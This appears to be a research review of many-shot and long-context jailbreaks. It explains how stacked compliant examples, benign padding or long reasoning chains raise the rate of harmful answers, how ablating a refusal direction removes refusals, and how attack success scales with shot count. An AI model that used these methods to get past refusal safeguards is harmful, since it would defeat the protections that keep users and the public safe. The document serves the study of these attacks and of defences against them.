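# Many-shot and long-context jailbreaks: diluted safety signals or learned behaviour?

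## What are many-shot and long-context jailbreaks, and what could explain them?

A jailbreak is an input that gets a large language model to answer a request its developers trained it to refuse. Many jailbreaks rely on wording, such as a persona, a fictional scenario, or a string of odd characters after the request, but many-shot and long-context jailbreaks rely on the amount of text around the request. The simplest versions state the harmful request in plain words.

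These attacks became practical when context windows grew. A context window is the amount of text a model can take as input, measured in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At the start of 2023, a typical window held about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay, according to *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a post by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. By April 2024, some models accepted a million tokens or more, the length of several long novels. The research paper behind the post, *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024), put the largest window of the time at 10 million tokens.

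### Two families of attack

A shot is an example, usually a question with an answer, placed in the prompt before the real request. A many-shot jailbreak strings together tens to hundreds of shots in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, and ends with the request the attacker wants answered. The attacker supplies both sides of the dialogue. Anthropic tested prompts with up to 256 shots. The model still refused after a handful of shots but answered after a very large number, and the share of harmful answers grew with the number of shots, following a power law. Few-shot jailbreaking had already used the same idea with short prompts.

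A padding jailbreak surrounds the harmful request with a lot of benign text. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) filled contexts of up to 128,000 tokens with harmful questions and answers, safe ones, ordinary prose, or meaningless "Lorem ipsum" filler. Safe and meaningless text also led models to comply with harmful requests. In several of Meta's open Llama models, it did so at least as often as the harmful examples, although most of these prompts also included an instruction to play a role.

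The model can also generate the padding itself. Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before they answer. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) got such models to work through long, harmless puzzles before they reached a harmful request. On 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the attack success rate (the share of requests that a judge rates as answered harmfully) was between 94% and 100% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, ChatGPT o4 Mini, Grok 3 Mini and Claude 4 Sonnet.

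The two families give a model different things to imitate. A hundred dialogues about weapons and fraud contain a pattern of harmful compliance that filler text lacks. Safe questions and answers are an intermediate case because they still show an assistant answering every question. Kim and colleagues suggest that their models picked up a general tendency to respond, whatever the content.

### Tokens, attention and features

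Chat models of this kind are transformers, which turn each input token into a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers, and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives. The running total at each token position is called the residual stream, and its value at a given layer and position is called an activation. Attention heads write to the residual stream by carrying information from one position to another, and multilayer perceptrons write to it by transforming the vector at each position separately.

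An attention head scores the current token and every token before it. The softmax function converts these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the head outputs a weighted average of information from those tokens. Because the total is fixed, any weight on new tokens reduces the weight on earlier ones. But a head can keep nearly all its weight on a few tokens if their scores are far enough above the rest, so prompt length alone does not determine how much attention a request loses.

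Attention in these models only runs backwards, so a token's activation depends only on that token and earlier ones. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, point out that a string appended after a harmful instruction therefore cannot change the activations already computed for that instruction. For the same reason, long-context attacks that rely on a long reasoning trace, which comes after the request, can only alter what later positions take from the request, while those that put shots or filler before the request can alter how the model represents the request itself.

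Many researchers assume that a model represents a feature, such as the sentiment or topic of a text, as a direction in the space of activations. Projecting an activation onto that direction measures the feature's strength. Superposition is the idea that a model packs more features into the space than the space has dimensions. A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, so any third must overlap with at least one of them. In thousands of dimensions, a model can fit a great many directions that are almost perpendicular. These directions still overlap slightly, so measuring one feature also picks up a little of every other active feature that overlaps with it.

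In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task or behaviour from examples in the prompt, with no change to its weights (the numbers set during training). For example, if a prompt gives several English words, each followed by its French translation, the model will usually translate the next word too. Anthropic regards many-shot jailbreaking as a special case of this ability.

### The refusal direction

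Refusal, too, appears to have a direction. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded its activations at the template tokens, the fixed markers between the end of the user's instruction and the start of the answer. For every layer and every one of these positions they took the mean activation over the harmful prompts and subtracted the mean over the harmless ones:

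r = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless)

Averaging cancels much of what is specific to individual prompts, leaving a vector along which the two sets differ. This gives one candidate for each layer and position. Arditi and colleagues tested the candidates on separate validation prompts and kept the one that did best. They looked for a vector that suppressed refusal when removed, produced refusal when added, and otherwise changed the model's behaviour little.

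A difference between two averages could merely accompany refusal without causing it, hence the need for interventions. Ablation erases the direction from an activation x:

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

Here r̂ is r scaled to length 1, and r̂ · x is the projection of the activation onto r̂. Arditi and colleagues applied this intervention at every layer and token position. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but the intervention lowered their refusal rates and led them to give unsafe answers. Adding r instead, x′ = x + r, at a single layer and every token position made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, Google's Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

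In most of the models, ablation changed scores on general tests of knowledge, reasoning and arithmetic very little, though accuracy fell consistently on TruthfulQA, whose questions touch on conspiracies and stereotypes. The result also holds in at least one reasoning model, Qwen3-14B. Zhao, Fu and colleagues found that ablation raised its attack success rate from 11% to 91%, and that addition cut its compliance with harmless requests from 94% to 1%. They then measured the refusal component, which is the projection of the final input token's activation onto the direction and can be tracked as a prompt or a reasoning trace grows.

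Arditi and colleagues had already used the direction to examine a short jailbreak, an optimised suffix appended to harmful instructions in Qwen 1.8B. The suffix reduced the direction's expression to about the level of harmless prompts. The eight attention heads that contributed most to the direction shifted their attention from the instruction to the suffix. A random suffix of the same length left the direction's expression high, so extra tokens alone were not enough to suppress it at that small scale. The analysis covered one suffix and one model, and did not test the effect of tens of thousands of extra tokens.

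The "refusal direction" is named for what the vector does. Arditi and colleagues concede that it might stand for "harm" or "danger", or for nothing with a simple name. Other directions can also mediate refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, reports that Wollschläger and colleagues found whole families of them in 2025, arranged in cones. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 categories of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and for lack of capability. It finds a distinct direction for each, although steering along any of them led to much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. A fall in the refusal component along one chosen direction is therefore good evidence that a signal has weakened, but it does not prove that every signal has.

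### Harmfulness and refusal

A model could fail to refuse a harmful request because it doesn't represent the request as harmful, or because it does but this doesn't lead to a refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that models can represent a request as harmful and still accept it. They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last template token before the answer, in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. Harmful requests that the models accepted lay mostly near other harmful requests at the end of the instruction, but near accepted harmless requests at the last template token. Activations therefore grouped by harmfulness at the first position and by refusal at the second. Removing the template tokens also weakened refusal, with Llama 3 8B refusing 58.9% of harmful requests instead of 96.0%.

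The difference of means at each place gives a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction. Steering along either one can make a model refuse a harmless request, but Zhao, Huang and colleagues distinguished the two directions with a reversed question. They appended to each instruction a question about whether it could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" for yes and "No" otherwise. The model normally answered "No" for a harmless instruction. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the model's assessment of the request, so it answered "Certainly" instead. Steering along the refusal direction pushed the model towards the language of refusal but generally left the "No" in place.

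An attack may therefore weaken one signal without weakening the other, and which signal weakens varies by attack. Some of the suffix and template jailbreaks that Zhao, Huang and colleagues tested lowered the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stayed high, whereas persuasive rewording sometimes lowered the harmfulness signal as well. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured three other attacks in Llama 3.1 8B. A persona prompt suppressed only the refusal signal, a semantic rewrite suppressed only the harmfulness signal, and disguising the request as computer code suppressed both. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) found that, in these jailbreaks, the contrast between harmful and harmless requests stayed strong at the request itself but weakened at the tokens where the answer begins. None of these comparisons includes a many-shot or padding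 jailbreak, so they suggest what to measure in long-context attacks but don't establish which signals those attacks weaken.

It also matters where in the prompt the refusal signal is measured. Hu and colleagues copied activations from harmful prompts into matching harmless ones, one position at a time, to see which positions could trigger a refusal. Across 40 pairs of prompts, the effect peaked just after the harmful word and was weaker at the final token. A long prompt could therefore have a low refusal component at its end and still have a strong signal earlier on.

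### Four candidate explanations

With these parts in hand, four explanations for the effect of a long context are available.

- Attention dilution is the fall in the share of attention that the harmful request receives as other tokens join the context. The heads that feed the refusal direction then pass on less information about the request, and the refusal component drops.
- Feature interference is noise in the reading of one feature from other active features whose directions overlap with it. A long and varied context may activate many features at once, and their combined overlaps could blur the refusal signal even if attention to the request holds up.
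- In-context learning of a compliant pattern means that the shots portray an assistant who answers everything and the model continues in the same way. This account needs no fading of the safety signal, and it predicts that harmful examples should work much better than filler.
- A positional out-of-distribution effect is a change in behaviour at token positions or prompt lengths that a stage of training did not cover. If developers carried out safety training mainly on short conversations, refusal might fail deep into a long context whatever text came before.

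The four mechanisms can act together. A prompt with 256 harmful dialogues gives the model a pattern to copy, but it also competes for attention, activates many features and moves the final request to a late position. Any of the four could therefore explain why the attack succeeds more often as the number of shots grows.

People often use "dilution" loosely for all four, which adds to the confusion. Zhao, Fu and colleagues apply the term "refusal dilution" both to a shift of attention away from harmful tokens and to a weaker refusal component. The attention shift is a specific mechanism, but the weaker refusal component is a symptom that interference, an unfamiliar position or a learned habit of compliance could also cause.

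## How does attack success grow with the number of examples?

Most of the evidence on this growth comes from experiments that Anthropic published in 2024. Developers have since replaced every model involved, so the success rates don't describe current models. The shape of the curve still matters because any explanation of the attack has to account for it.

### The experiments

Anthropic generated its shots with a "helpful-only" model, which was trained to follow instructions but was not trained to refuse harmful ones. The researchers shuffled the shots and tested three kinds of task.

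- Malicious use cases were requests for help with, for example, weapons or disinformation. They fell into four categories: violent or hateful content, deception, discrimination, and illegal or regulated goods.
- Malevolent personality tests were yes-or-no questions that probe for traits such as psychopathy and narcissism. The shots gave the answers of someone with the trait.
- Opportunities to insult were 568 harmless questions, which the assistant in the shots answered with abuse.

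A safe model needs to refuse only in the malicious use cases. In the other tasks, it can answer the question as long as it doesn't imitate the answers in the shots.

In Anthropic's summary, the attack failed on Claude 2.0 with 5 shots and worked consistently with 256. The point at which it took hold varied a lot between tasks, however. Claude 2.0 insulted the user more than half the time after about 8 shots, and more than 90% of the time after 256. On the personality tests, it gave the malevolent answer almost every time once the prompt held more than 128 shots. Malicious requests needed longer prompts, as these attack success rates show:

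| Shots | Violent or hateful | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

Claude 2.0 also judged the answers, classifying each as a refusal or a potentially harmful response. It agreed with human labels on about 98% of a 2,000-answer test set. Anthropic saw no plateau in the rate of harmful responses with prompts of up to nearly 70,000 tokens. But growth slowed in the discrimination category, where the rate almost doubled between 64 and 128 shots and then rose by only three percentage points. Even at 205 shots, the attack failed on more than a quarter of the requests in every category.

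Anthropic compared Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B on the psychopathy questions. With around 128 shots, each model gave the psychopathic answer nearly every time. A separate group within the research team repeated the attack on Claude 2.0, using its own code and 200 requests from HarmBench. With 128 shots, the attack succeeded on 31% of the requests. The best earlier attack in the comparison, which also needed no access to the model's weights, succeeded on 2%.

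### The power law

Success rates reveal little at low shot counts. The smallest non-zero rate in the full results is 0.39%, or one answer in 256, and anything much rarer will usually show up as zero. Anthropic therefore also measured negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is minus the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a particular response. The response here is a harmful answer that the researchers had prepared in advance:

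NLL = E[−log P(a\* | q₁, a₁, …, qₙ, aₙ, q\*)]

The pairs (q₁, a₁) to (qₙ, aₙ) are the shots, q\* is the target question, and a\* is the harmful reference answer. E is the average over many choices of shots and targets. With natural logarithms, the NLL is measured in nats. An NLL of 0 means the model is certain to give the reference answer, 1 nat corresponds to a probability of 37%, and 10 nats to about 0.005%.

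One pass through a long prompt yields many such measurements, because the probability of each answer depends only on the text before it. For example, the tenth answer gives the NLL after nine shots. NLL is also a smooth measure and less sensitive to small formatting changes, as *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026) notes about language model evaluation in general.

On all three kinds of task, the average NLL followed a power law in the number of shots, n:

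expected NLL = C n^(−α) + K

C sets the height of the curve at one shot, where the NLL is C + K. The exponent α sets how quickly the curve falls. Quadrupling the number of shots divides the first term by 4^α. K is the level the curve approaches as the number of shots grows. If K were 0.7 nats, the probability of a given reference answer would level off at about 50%.

When K is 0, taking logarithms gives

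log NLL = log C − α log n

which is a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes. Its intercept is log C and its slope is −α. Anthropic treats the intercept as a measure of how likely the harmful answer is with no shots at all. Strictly, the formula is infinite at n = 0, so the researchers also tried a version that stays finite there, C(1 + n/n₀)^(−α) + K, where n₀ is another fitted constant. It described the psychopathy results accurately even at low shot counts, although they acknowledged that the extra parameter might be the only reason.

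Suppose, purely for illustration, that C is 10 nats, α is 0.5 and K is 0:

| Shots | NLL (nats) | Probability of the reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 4 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 16 | 2.5 | 8% |
| 64 | 1.25 | 29% |
| 256 | 0.625 | 54% |

The negative log-likelihood of the harmful response halves with every fourfold increase in shots throughout. The probability of that response stays near zero for the first few shots and then climbs steeply. An attack can therefore fail at 5 shots and work at 256 without the model crossing any threshold.

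The exponent matters a great deal in long contexts. With the same numbers, bringing the NLL down to 1 nat takes 100 shots. Doubling C raises that to 400, while halving α raises it to 10,000. Anthropic therefore judged defences largely by whether they lowered the exponent, which ordinary safety training did not.

### What moved the intercept and the exponent

On the insult task, Anthropic changed the prompt format by swapping the user and assistant labels, translating them into another language, or replacing them with "Question" and "Answer". These changes shifted the curve's intercept considerably but left its slope about the same. If anything, the unfamiliar formats made the attack more effective, perhaps because they looked unlike the data used for safety training.

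Measurements of a model's activations suggest that it adapts to an unfamiliar format within a few shots. Anthropic averaged the difference between activations at user and assistant labels over 1,000 conversations to get a direction that separates the two roles. The researchers then replaced these labels with unrelated words, such as "banana" and "orange". Over the first few shots, the activations at each word came to align with the role it stood for.

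Format can affect the exponent too, at least in a small model. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) repeated the NLL measurements on Llama 3.1 8B with up to 48 shots and found the same downward trend. When they replaced the standard labels with random substitutes, the slope became flatter on three sets of harmful questions but stayed the same on insults. They suspect that a model of this size struggles to parse new labels. Anthropic reported the effect of format on the slope only for insults, where the two studies agree, so its finding may not extend to harmful requests. Anthropic also published its curves without error bars, so a modest change in slope is hard to rule out.

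Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had larger exponents and needed fewer shots, which led Anthropic to warn that they might be more vulnerable to the attack. Size does not have this effect on every task. In an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters, a single exponent fitted all sizes on TruthfulQA and on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and size changed only the floor, K. A shared exponent did not fit the results on the psychopathy questions.

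The exponent was similar across the four categories of malicious request. When the target came from a different category than the shots, success depended heavily on whether the shots covered one subject or several. Anthropic tested this with deception as the target. The attack failed when the shots came only from discrimination, but when they came from every category except deception, it worked about as well as it did with matching examples. Most of the other categories showed the same broad pattern, although leaving out the target's own category usually reduced success somewhat.

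One reading is that the model learns something specific to discrimination from a run of discriminatory answers, but a more general rule from a varied set. But the topic tests measured success rates rather than NLL, so they do not show whether diversity changes the intercept or the exponent.

Kim and colleagues, however, found that shots on mixed topics did not consistently outperform shots on a single topic in Llama and Qwen models. They suggest their result may differ from Anthropic's because they used public datasets, whereas Anthropic generated new examples that may have contained harmful patterns the models had not seen. The two results may not conflict directly, since Kim and colleagues compared sets of shots on a fixed list of 50 requests, while Anthropic withheld the target's category.

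### Why NLL and success rate can disagree

A model can comply with a request in countless ways, and NLL tracks only one of them. The probability of the reference answer is the product of the probability that the model complies at all and the probability that it then chooses exactly those words:

P(a\*) = P(comply) × P(a\* | comply)

Taking minus the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

NLL = −log P(comply) − log P(a\* | comply)

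Shots can lower the wording term, −log P(a\* | comply), by showing the model the length, layout and tone of the answers. The NLL then falls even if the model is no more likely to comply.

The personality tests have one-word answers, which leave little wording to learn, so NLL is a fairly direct guide to success on them. It is a less direct guide for long answers, because the model can comply in different words. Anthropic added up the NLL over every token of the answer, and on the malicious use cases the totals were between roughly 400 and 560 nats. Even 400 nats corresponds to a probability of about 10^(−174), so Claude 2.0 would essentially never have produced that exact text, yet it complied with 37% of the deception requests after 64 shots.

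By a rough calculation, compliance accounts for little of such a total. Success on the deception requests rose from 0.39% at 1 shot to 36.7% at 64. The negative logarithm of the success rate therefore fell from about 5.5 to 1.0, and a drop of 4.5 nats would be barely visible on a curve that high. Compliance could contribute more than this, because requests that the model is almost certain to refuse weigh heavily in an average of logarithms. Still, much of the visible fall on long answers probably comes from the model learning their style and length.

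Ackerman and Panickssery call NLL a proxy for success, but in some of their results a lower NLL did not mean more successful attacks. They averaged the NLL over each answer's tokens rather than summing it. With random labels, the NLL on one set of harmful questions kept falling as they added shots, but at 48 shots two other language models acting as judges rated 99% of the answers appropriate. With the standard labels, the judges rated about 55% appropriate.

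The slope alone is also a poor predictor of whether an attack of a given length will work, because the height of the curve matters as much. In their insult results, the slope was the same with both kinds of label, but 96% to 97% of answers were inappropriate with the standard labels and 54% to 73% with the random ones.

If NLL falls but no attacks succeed, the model may be learning only style, or compliance may be growing more likely while remaining too rare to appear in a sample of answers. Anthropic wanted to use NLL to detect the second case, but the NLL of a single reference answer cannot distinguish it from the first.

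Success rates are also an imperfect measure because they depend on the judge and the requests. For insults with random labels, two judges scored the same answers and arrived at success rates of 54% and 73%.

### When more shots stop helping

Later experiments that measured success directly did not always find a steady rise. *PANDAS* (Ma, Pan and Farahmand, 2025) tested ordinary many-shot prompts on Llama 3.1 8B with 520 harmful instructions from AdvBench, another standard test set. The attack success rate rose from 16% at 16 shots to 45% at 64, then fell to 42% at 128. On HarmBench, it fell from 43% at 64 shots to 40% at 128. Drops this small could be due to chance, but the earlier growth had stopped.

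Ma and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Models of around 8 billion parameters may use very long inputs less effectively than larger models do. Developers also knew about the attack by the time they released these models, and if they trained against it at particular shot counts, its success might rise and fall with length. Both possibilities are consistent with the power law, because NLL can keep falling after the success rate has stalled, but they make it risky to forecast success at 500 shots from a curve that ends at 50.

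The number of attempts also affects these rates. Ma and colleagues tried each request three times and counted a success if any attempt worked. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) discusses a power law for repeated attempts, in which the negative logarithm of the average success rate falls as a power of the number of independent attempts at the same request. This law is separate from the many-shot law because it doesn't require any examples in the prompt.

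Kim and colleagues measured success rates instead of NLL and found a more complicated curve. When the prompt included a role-play instruction, success peaked at 512 to 1,024 tokens, declined, and rose again near the maximum length of 128,000 tokens. With a safe instruction, the main effect was the late rise. The early peak therefore seems to come largely from the role-play instruction, which is itself a jailbreak technique. The dip is harder to explain if every extra example helps, and Kim and colleagues use it to support their argument that length matters more than content.

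Uneven gains also occur on harmless tasks. *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation* (2024) reports tests of eleven open models on prompts of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. With more examples, performance on classification improved steadily, but gains on summarisation slowed. A stalled success rate alone is therefore not evidence that a jailbreak works by something other than in-context learning.

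A smooth curve is also not necessarily a power law. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) derives a different formula from the idea that in-context learning approximates Bayesian inference. In experiments with GPT-2 models, this formula fitted about as well as the existing laws.

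## Does the power law show that the model is learning from the examples?

Anthropic attributes many-shot jailbreaking to in-context learning largely because harmless tasks produce the same kind of curve. It tested six question-answering datasets unrelated to safety, including TriviaQA (general knowledge), LogiQA (logical reasoning) and CREAK (true-or-false statements that need common sense). On these tasks too, the NLL of the target answer fell roughly as a power law in the number of examples. If ordinary in-context learning and many-shot jailbreaking both follow power laws, the same mechanism may produce both.

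Anthropic called the patterns "strikingly similar" in its blog post, while the research paper claims only "some evidence" of related mechanisms. If the mechanism is shared, a developer could hardly block the attack without also damaging the model's ability to learn from legitimate examples.

The comparison has gaps, however. Anthropic ran the harmless tasks on the base model for Claude 2.0, but ran the attacks on fine-tuned models. The curves are also similar only in their general form. In Anthropic's older family of models, one exponent fitted every model size on two harmless tasks but not on the psychopathy questions, which is a little surprising if one mechanism produces all the curves. As further support, Anthropic cites a 2023 finding by Xiong and colleagues that a model's loss on text falls as a power of the number of preceding tokens. But ordinary text isn't a list of worked examples,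 so a power law can evidently appear without such a list.

### Two toy models of in-context learning

Anthropic also developed two simplified models of how a power law could arise. Both build on induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. For example, after "A B … A", an induction head makes "B" more likely.

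The toy models extend this idea from single tokens to whole shots. The early layers gather the information in each shot at its last token. A single attention head in a middle layer then attends equally to these last tokens and writes their average to a token in the final question. This average is the only information about the shots that reaches the later layers, which use it to answer the question.

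Let vᵢ be what the head would write if it attended only to shot i. With n shots, it writes

h = (v₁ + … + vₙ) / n

These are vectors, but treating them as single numbers keeps the algebra short. If the shots are random draws with mean v̄ and variance σ², then h also has mean v̄, while its variance is only σ²/n. Let f(h) be the probability that the attack succeeds. For h close to v̄,

f(h) ≈ f(v̄) + f′(v̄)(h − v̄) + ½ f″(v̄)(h − v̄)²

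The middle term averages to zero, and the average of (h − v̄)² is σ²/n, so

expected success ≈ f(v̄) + f″(v̄) σ² / 2n

Success therefore approaches a limit, f(v̄), and the gap between them shrinks as 1/n, a power law with an exponent of 1. The NLL approaches its own limit with the same exponent if f(v̄) is above zero, because the logarithm is nearly a straight line over a small range.

This is an odd kind of learning, because on average the head writes the same thing after one shot as after a hundred, and extra shots only reduce the noise. More shots raise the success rate only if f bends downwards at v̄ (f″(v̄) < 0), and they lower it if f bends upwards there.

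The other toy model adds the special token that marks the start of the input, which always receives some attention. If its attention score is lower than each shot's by δ, the softmax gives it e^(−δ) times the weight of one shot. On average, the head then writes

h = (n v̄ + e^(−δ) v_start) / (n + e^(−δ))

The start token's share of the attention is e^(−δ) / (n + e^(−δ)), which also falls roughly as 1/n. If δ is 0, the share is 50% with one shot, 10% with nine and 1% with 99. In this derivation, success changes because a fixed piece of text loses attention as the prompt grows. So one of Anthropic's two derivations of a power law for in-context learning relies on attention dilution, which is a rival explanation of the jailbreak. The arithmetic would be the same if the fixed text were a safety signal instead of the start token.

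Anthropic left testing both mechanisms in real models to future work. In their current form, both give an exponent of 1 for every task and model, but the exponents Anthropic measured on jailbreaks rose with model size.

Arora and colleagues conclude for a different reason that the toy account can't be the real mechanism. In real models, they found that curves that level off at both ends tend to fit better than a plain power law, which levels off only as the number of shots grows. But the averaging result is an approximation for large n and makes no firm prediction about the first few shots. The start token's share, 1 / (1 + n/n₀) with n₀ = e^(−δ), is also finite at zero shots. It has the same form as the modified law that Anthropic fitted to the psychopathy results, with an exponent of 1.

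### Examples as evidence

On a Bayesian account, the shots are evidence about which kind of text the model is continuing. Its training data contained many kinds of dialogue, and in some of them the speaker answers anything. A prompt full of compliant answers makes it more probable that this is such a dialogue, and the model's prediction of the next answer shifts accordingly. In terms of odds, Bayes' theorem is a simple sum:

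log(posterior odds) = log(prior odds) + total evidence

The prior odds are the odds, before any shots, that the assistant is compliant rather than cautious. The evidence in a shot is the logarithm of the ratio of the shot's probability if the assistant is compliant to its probability if the assistant is cautious.

Suppose that the prior odds are 1 in 10,000 and each shot adds 0.1 nat. The log-odds start at −9.2 and rise by 0.1 per shot:

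| Shots | Log-odds | Probability of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −9.2 | 0.01% |
| 32 | −6.0 | 0.2% |
| 64 | −2.8 | 6% |
| 92 | 0.0 | 50% |
| 128 | 3.6 | 97% |

Evidence accumulates at a constant rate, but almost all of the visible change happens between about 60 and 130 shots, so the curve is S-shaped (a sigmoid).

An increment of 0.1 nat means that a shot is only about 10% more probable from a compliant assistant than from a cautious one. A full answer to a dangerous question ought to be far stronger evidence, and an ideal reasoner would conclude after a shot or two that the assistant is compliant. A Bayesian account has to assume either an extremely low prior or a model that uses only a fraction of the evidence in the prompt to explain why Claude 2.0 needed dozens of shots.

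The simple version also gives the wrong shape for the NLL. Under a power law with no floor, every fourfold increase in shots divides the NLL by the same number. In this example, the NLL is instead divided by about 1.2 from 4 shots to 16, by 2.7 from 16 to 64, and by more than 30 million from 64 to 256.

The average can still follow a power law if requests vary. Suppose the prior odds stay at 1 in 10,000, but the evidence per shot is spread evenly across requests between 0 and 1 nat. Each request still follows its own sigmoid, but from about 16 shots onwards the average NLL is very close to 44/n, a power law with an exponent of 1. This happens because a shrinking minority of requests, those with the least evidence per shot, contributes most of the average. A different spread gives a different exponent, so the exponent may reflect the mix of requests as much as the speed of learning on any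 one of them.

A richer set of hypotheses would also produce a power law. The model might estimate how often this assistant complies, rather than choose between two kinds of assistant. If it starts by treating every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then after n compliant shots the probability of another is (n + 1)/(n + 2), by Laplace's rule of succession. The NLL is then close to 1/n for large n. Bayesian inference is therefore compatible with a power law, but only with further assumptions about what varies.

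### What the Bayesian law implies about suppressed behaviour

Arora and colleagues turned the two-hypothesis version into a formula that they could fit to real curves. The probability of the next example is

p = (ρ₊ P₊^(κn+1) + ρ₋ P₋^(κn+1)) / (ρ₊ P₊^(κn) + ρ₋ P₋^(κn))

Here ρ₊ is the prior probability of the behaviour in the examples, and ρ₋ is that of the alternative. P₊ and P₋ are the probabilities of each example under the two behaviours. The model may make more or less than one full update per example, and the efficiency κ accounts for this, so the evidence per example is κ log(P₊/P₋). As n grows, p approaches P₊, which may be well below 1. The derivation assumes all the examples are identical.

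Arora and colleagues first tested the formula on small models trained from scratch on GINC, an artificial dataset. Its text comes from five random processes, each generating strings of symbols by its own rules. All five were equally common in training, and the fitted priors were roughly equal, which suggests that the parameters measure what they are supposed to. When they fitted each law to only the first 5% of a curve, the Bayesian law predicted the rest best, with an average error of 0.049 against 0.062 for the power law. When they used the first 20%, the power law did slightly better in models with eight or more layers.

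The researchers also used the artificial setting to imitate safety training. They fine-tuned the models on one process, then used examples to bring back the other four. Light fine-tuning sharply lowered the prior on the unwanted processes but left most of the models' knowledge of them intact, so the examples could revive them. Suppressing them despite the examples took more training, and larger models needed more than smaller ones.

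If safety training changes only the prior, the attack needs more shots but can still succeed. In the worked example, cutting the prior odds from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million raises the number of shots needed for even odds from 92 to 138. Anthropic cites a theoretical result by Wolf and colleagues that, if a model performs Bayesian inference over its context, some sufficiently long prompt can elicit any behaviour the model is capable of.

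To see whether real safety training works like this, Arora and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Their tests included personality questions and a many-shot jailbreak dataset built from HarmBench. Instruction tuning lowered the fitted prior on the unsafe behaviours, but with enough examples the posterior still approached its maximum. They conclude that instruction tuning changes the prior but not what the model knows about each task.

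"Merely" is too strong, because tuning clearly changed more than the prior in the paper's own fits. On the jailbreak dataset, P₊, the ceiling on the probability of compliance, fell from 0.85 in the base model to 0.39 in the tuned one. On the psychopathy questions, the efficiency fell from 0.155 to 0.064 while P₊ rose from 0.61 to 1.00. Efficiency alone doesn't determine how fast a model learns, since the evidence per shot also depends on P₊ and P₋.

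The jailbreak fits are also the least reliable. Across seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models, the Bayesian law's typical error was 1% to 11% of the average probability on the personality questions, but 19% to 121% on the jailbreak dataset. The other laws mostly fit the jailbreak data about as badly. This may be partly because small models rarely complied, which makes any error look large relative to the average. Arora and colleagues also tracked only the probability of a fixed opening phrase, not a whole answer, and used contexts of no more than about 8,000 tokens.

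Arora and colleagues compared four laws, whose average errors over all the datasets lay between 0.160 and 0.168. Most of the differences were not statistically significant, so they don't claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian, only that the models' behaviour is compatible with this.

### Combining examples with steering

A stricter test is to intervene on the model and check whether the curve moves as the theory predicts. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, did this with activation steering, which adds a chosen vector to a model's activations. They built their vectors as differences of means, like the refusal direction. Their formula adds the effects of steering and of the examples together:

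log-odds = a m + b + γ n^(1−α)

The log-odds are for the model answering in character as a given persona, such as a psychopath. Here m is the steering strength and a is its effect per unit. The constant b is the log prior odds, and the last term is the evidence from n examples. If α is 0, every example counts equally, as in the worked example above. A positive α makes later examples count for less and stretches the sigmoid. If α were 0.5 and the odds were still even at 92 shots, the probability would be 18% instead of 6% at 64 shots, and 84% instead of 97% at 128 shots.

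Bigelow and colleagues assumed this discount and chose its form to match the power laws that Anthropic and others had measured, so a good fit isn't independent evidence that Bayesian inference produces power laws. Even with the discount, the formula doesn't yield an exact power law. Far beyond the crossover, the NLL for a given prompt length falls roughly as e^(−γn^(1−α)), which is eventually faster than any power law, although the two curves may be hard to tell apart within 128 shots.

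The main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B and five personas: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, and two forms of nihilism. Each persona had 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and the in-character answer was "yes" for half and "no" for the rest. Bigelow and colleagues varied the number of examples and the steering strength together, then fitted the four constants a, b, γ and α to the average behaviour. They tested the fit on held-out steering strengths.

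The predicted and measured probabilities had a correlation of 0.98. The formula also predicts the crossover, the number of examples at which the odds become even:

n\* = (−(a m + b) / γ)^(1/(1−α))

Here the correlation was 0.97. Steering therefore substitutes for examples, often for many of them. With α at 0.5, steering that removes half of the initial log-odds deficit would cut the number of examples needed by three quarters, from 92 to 23 in the case above.

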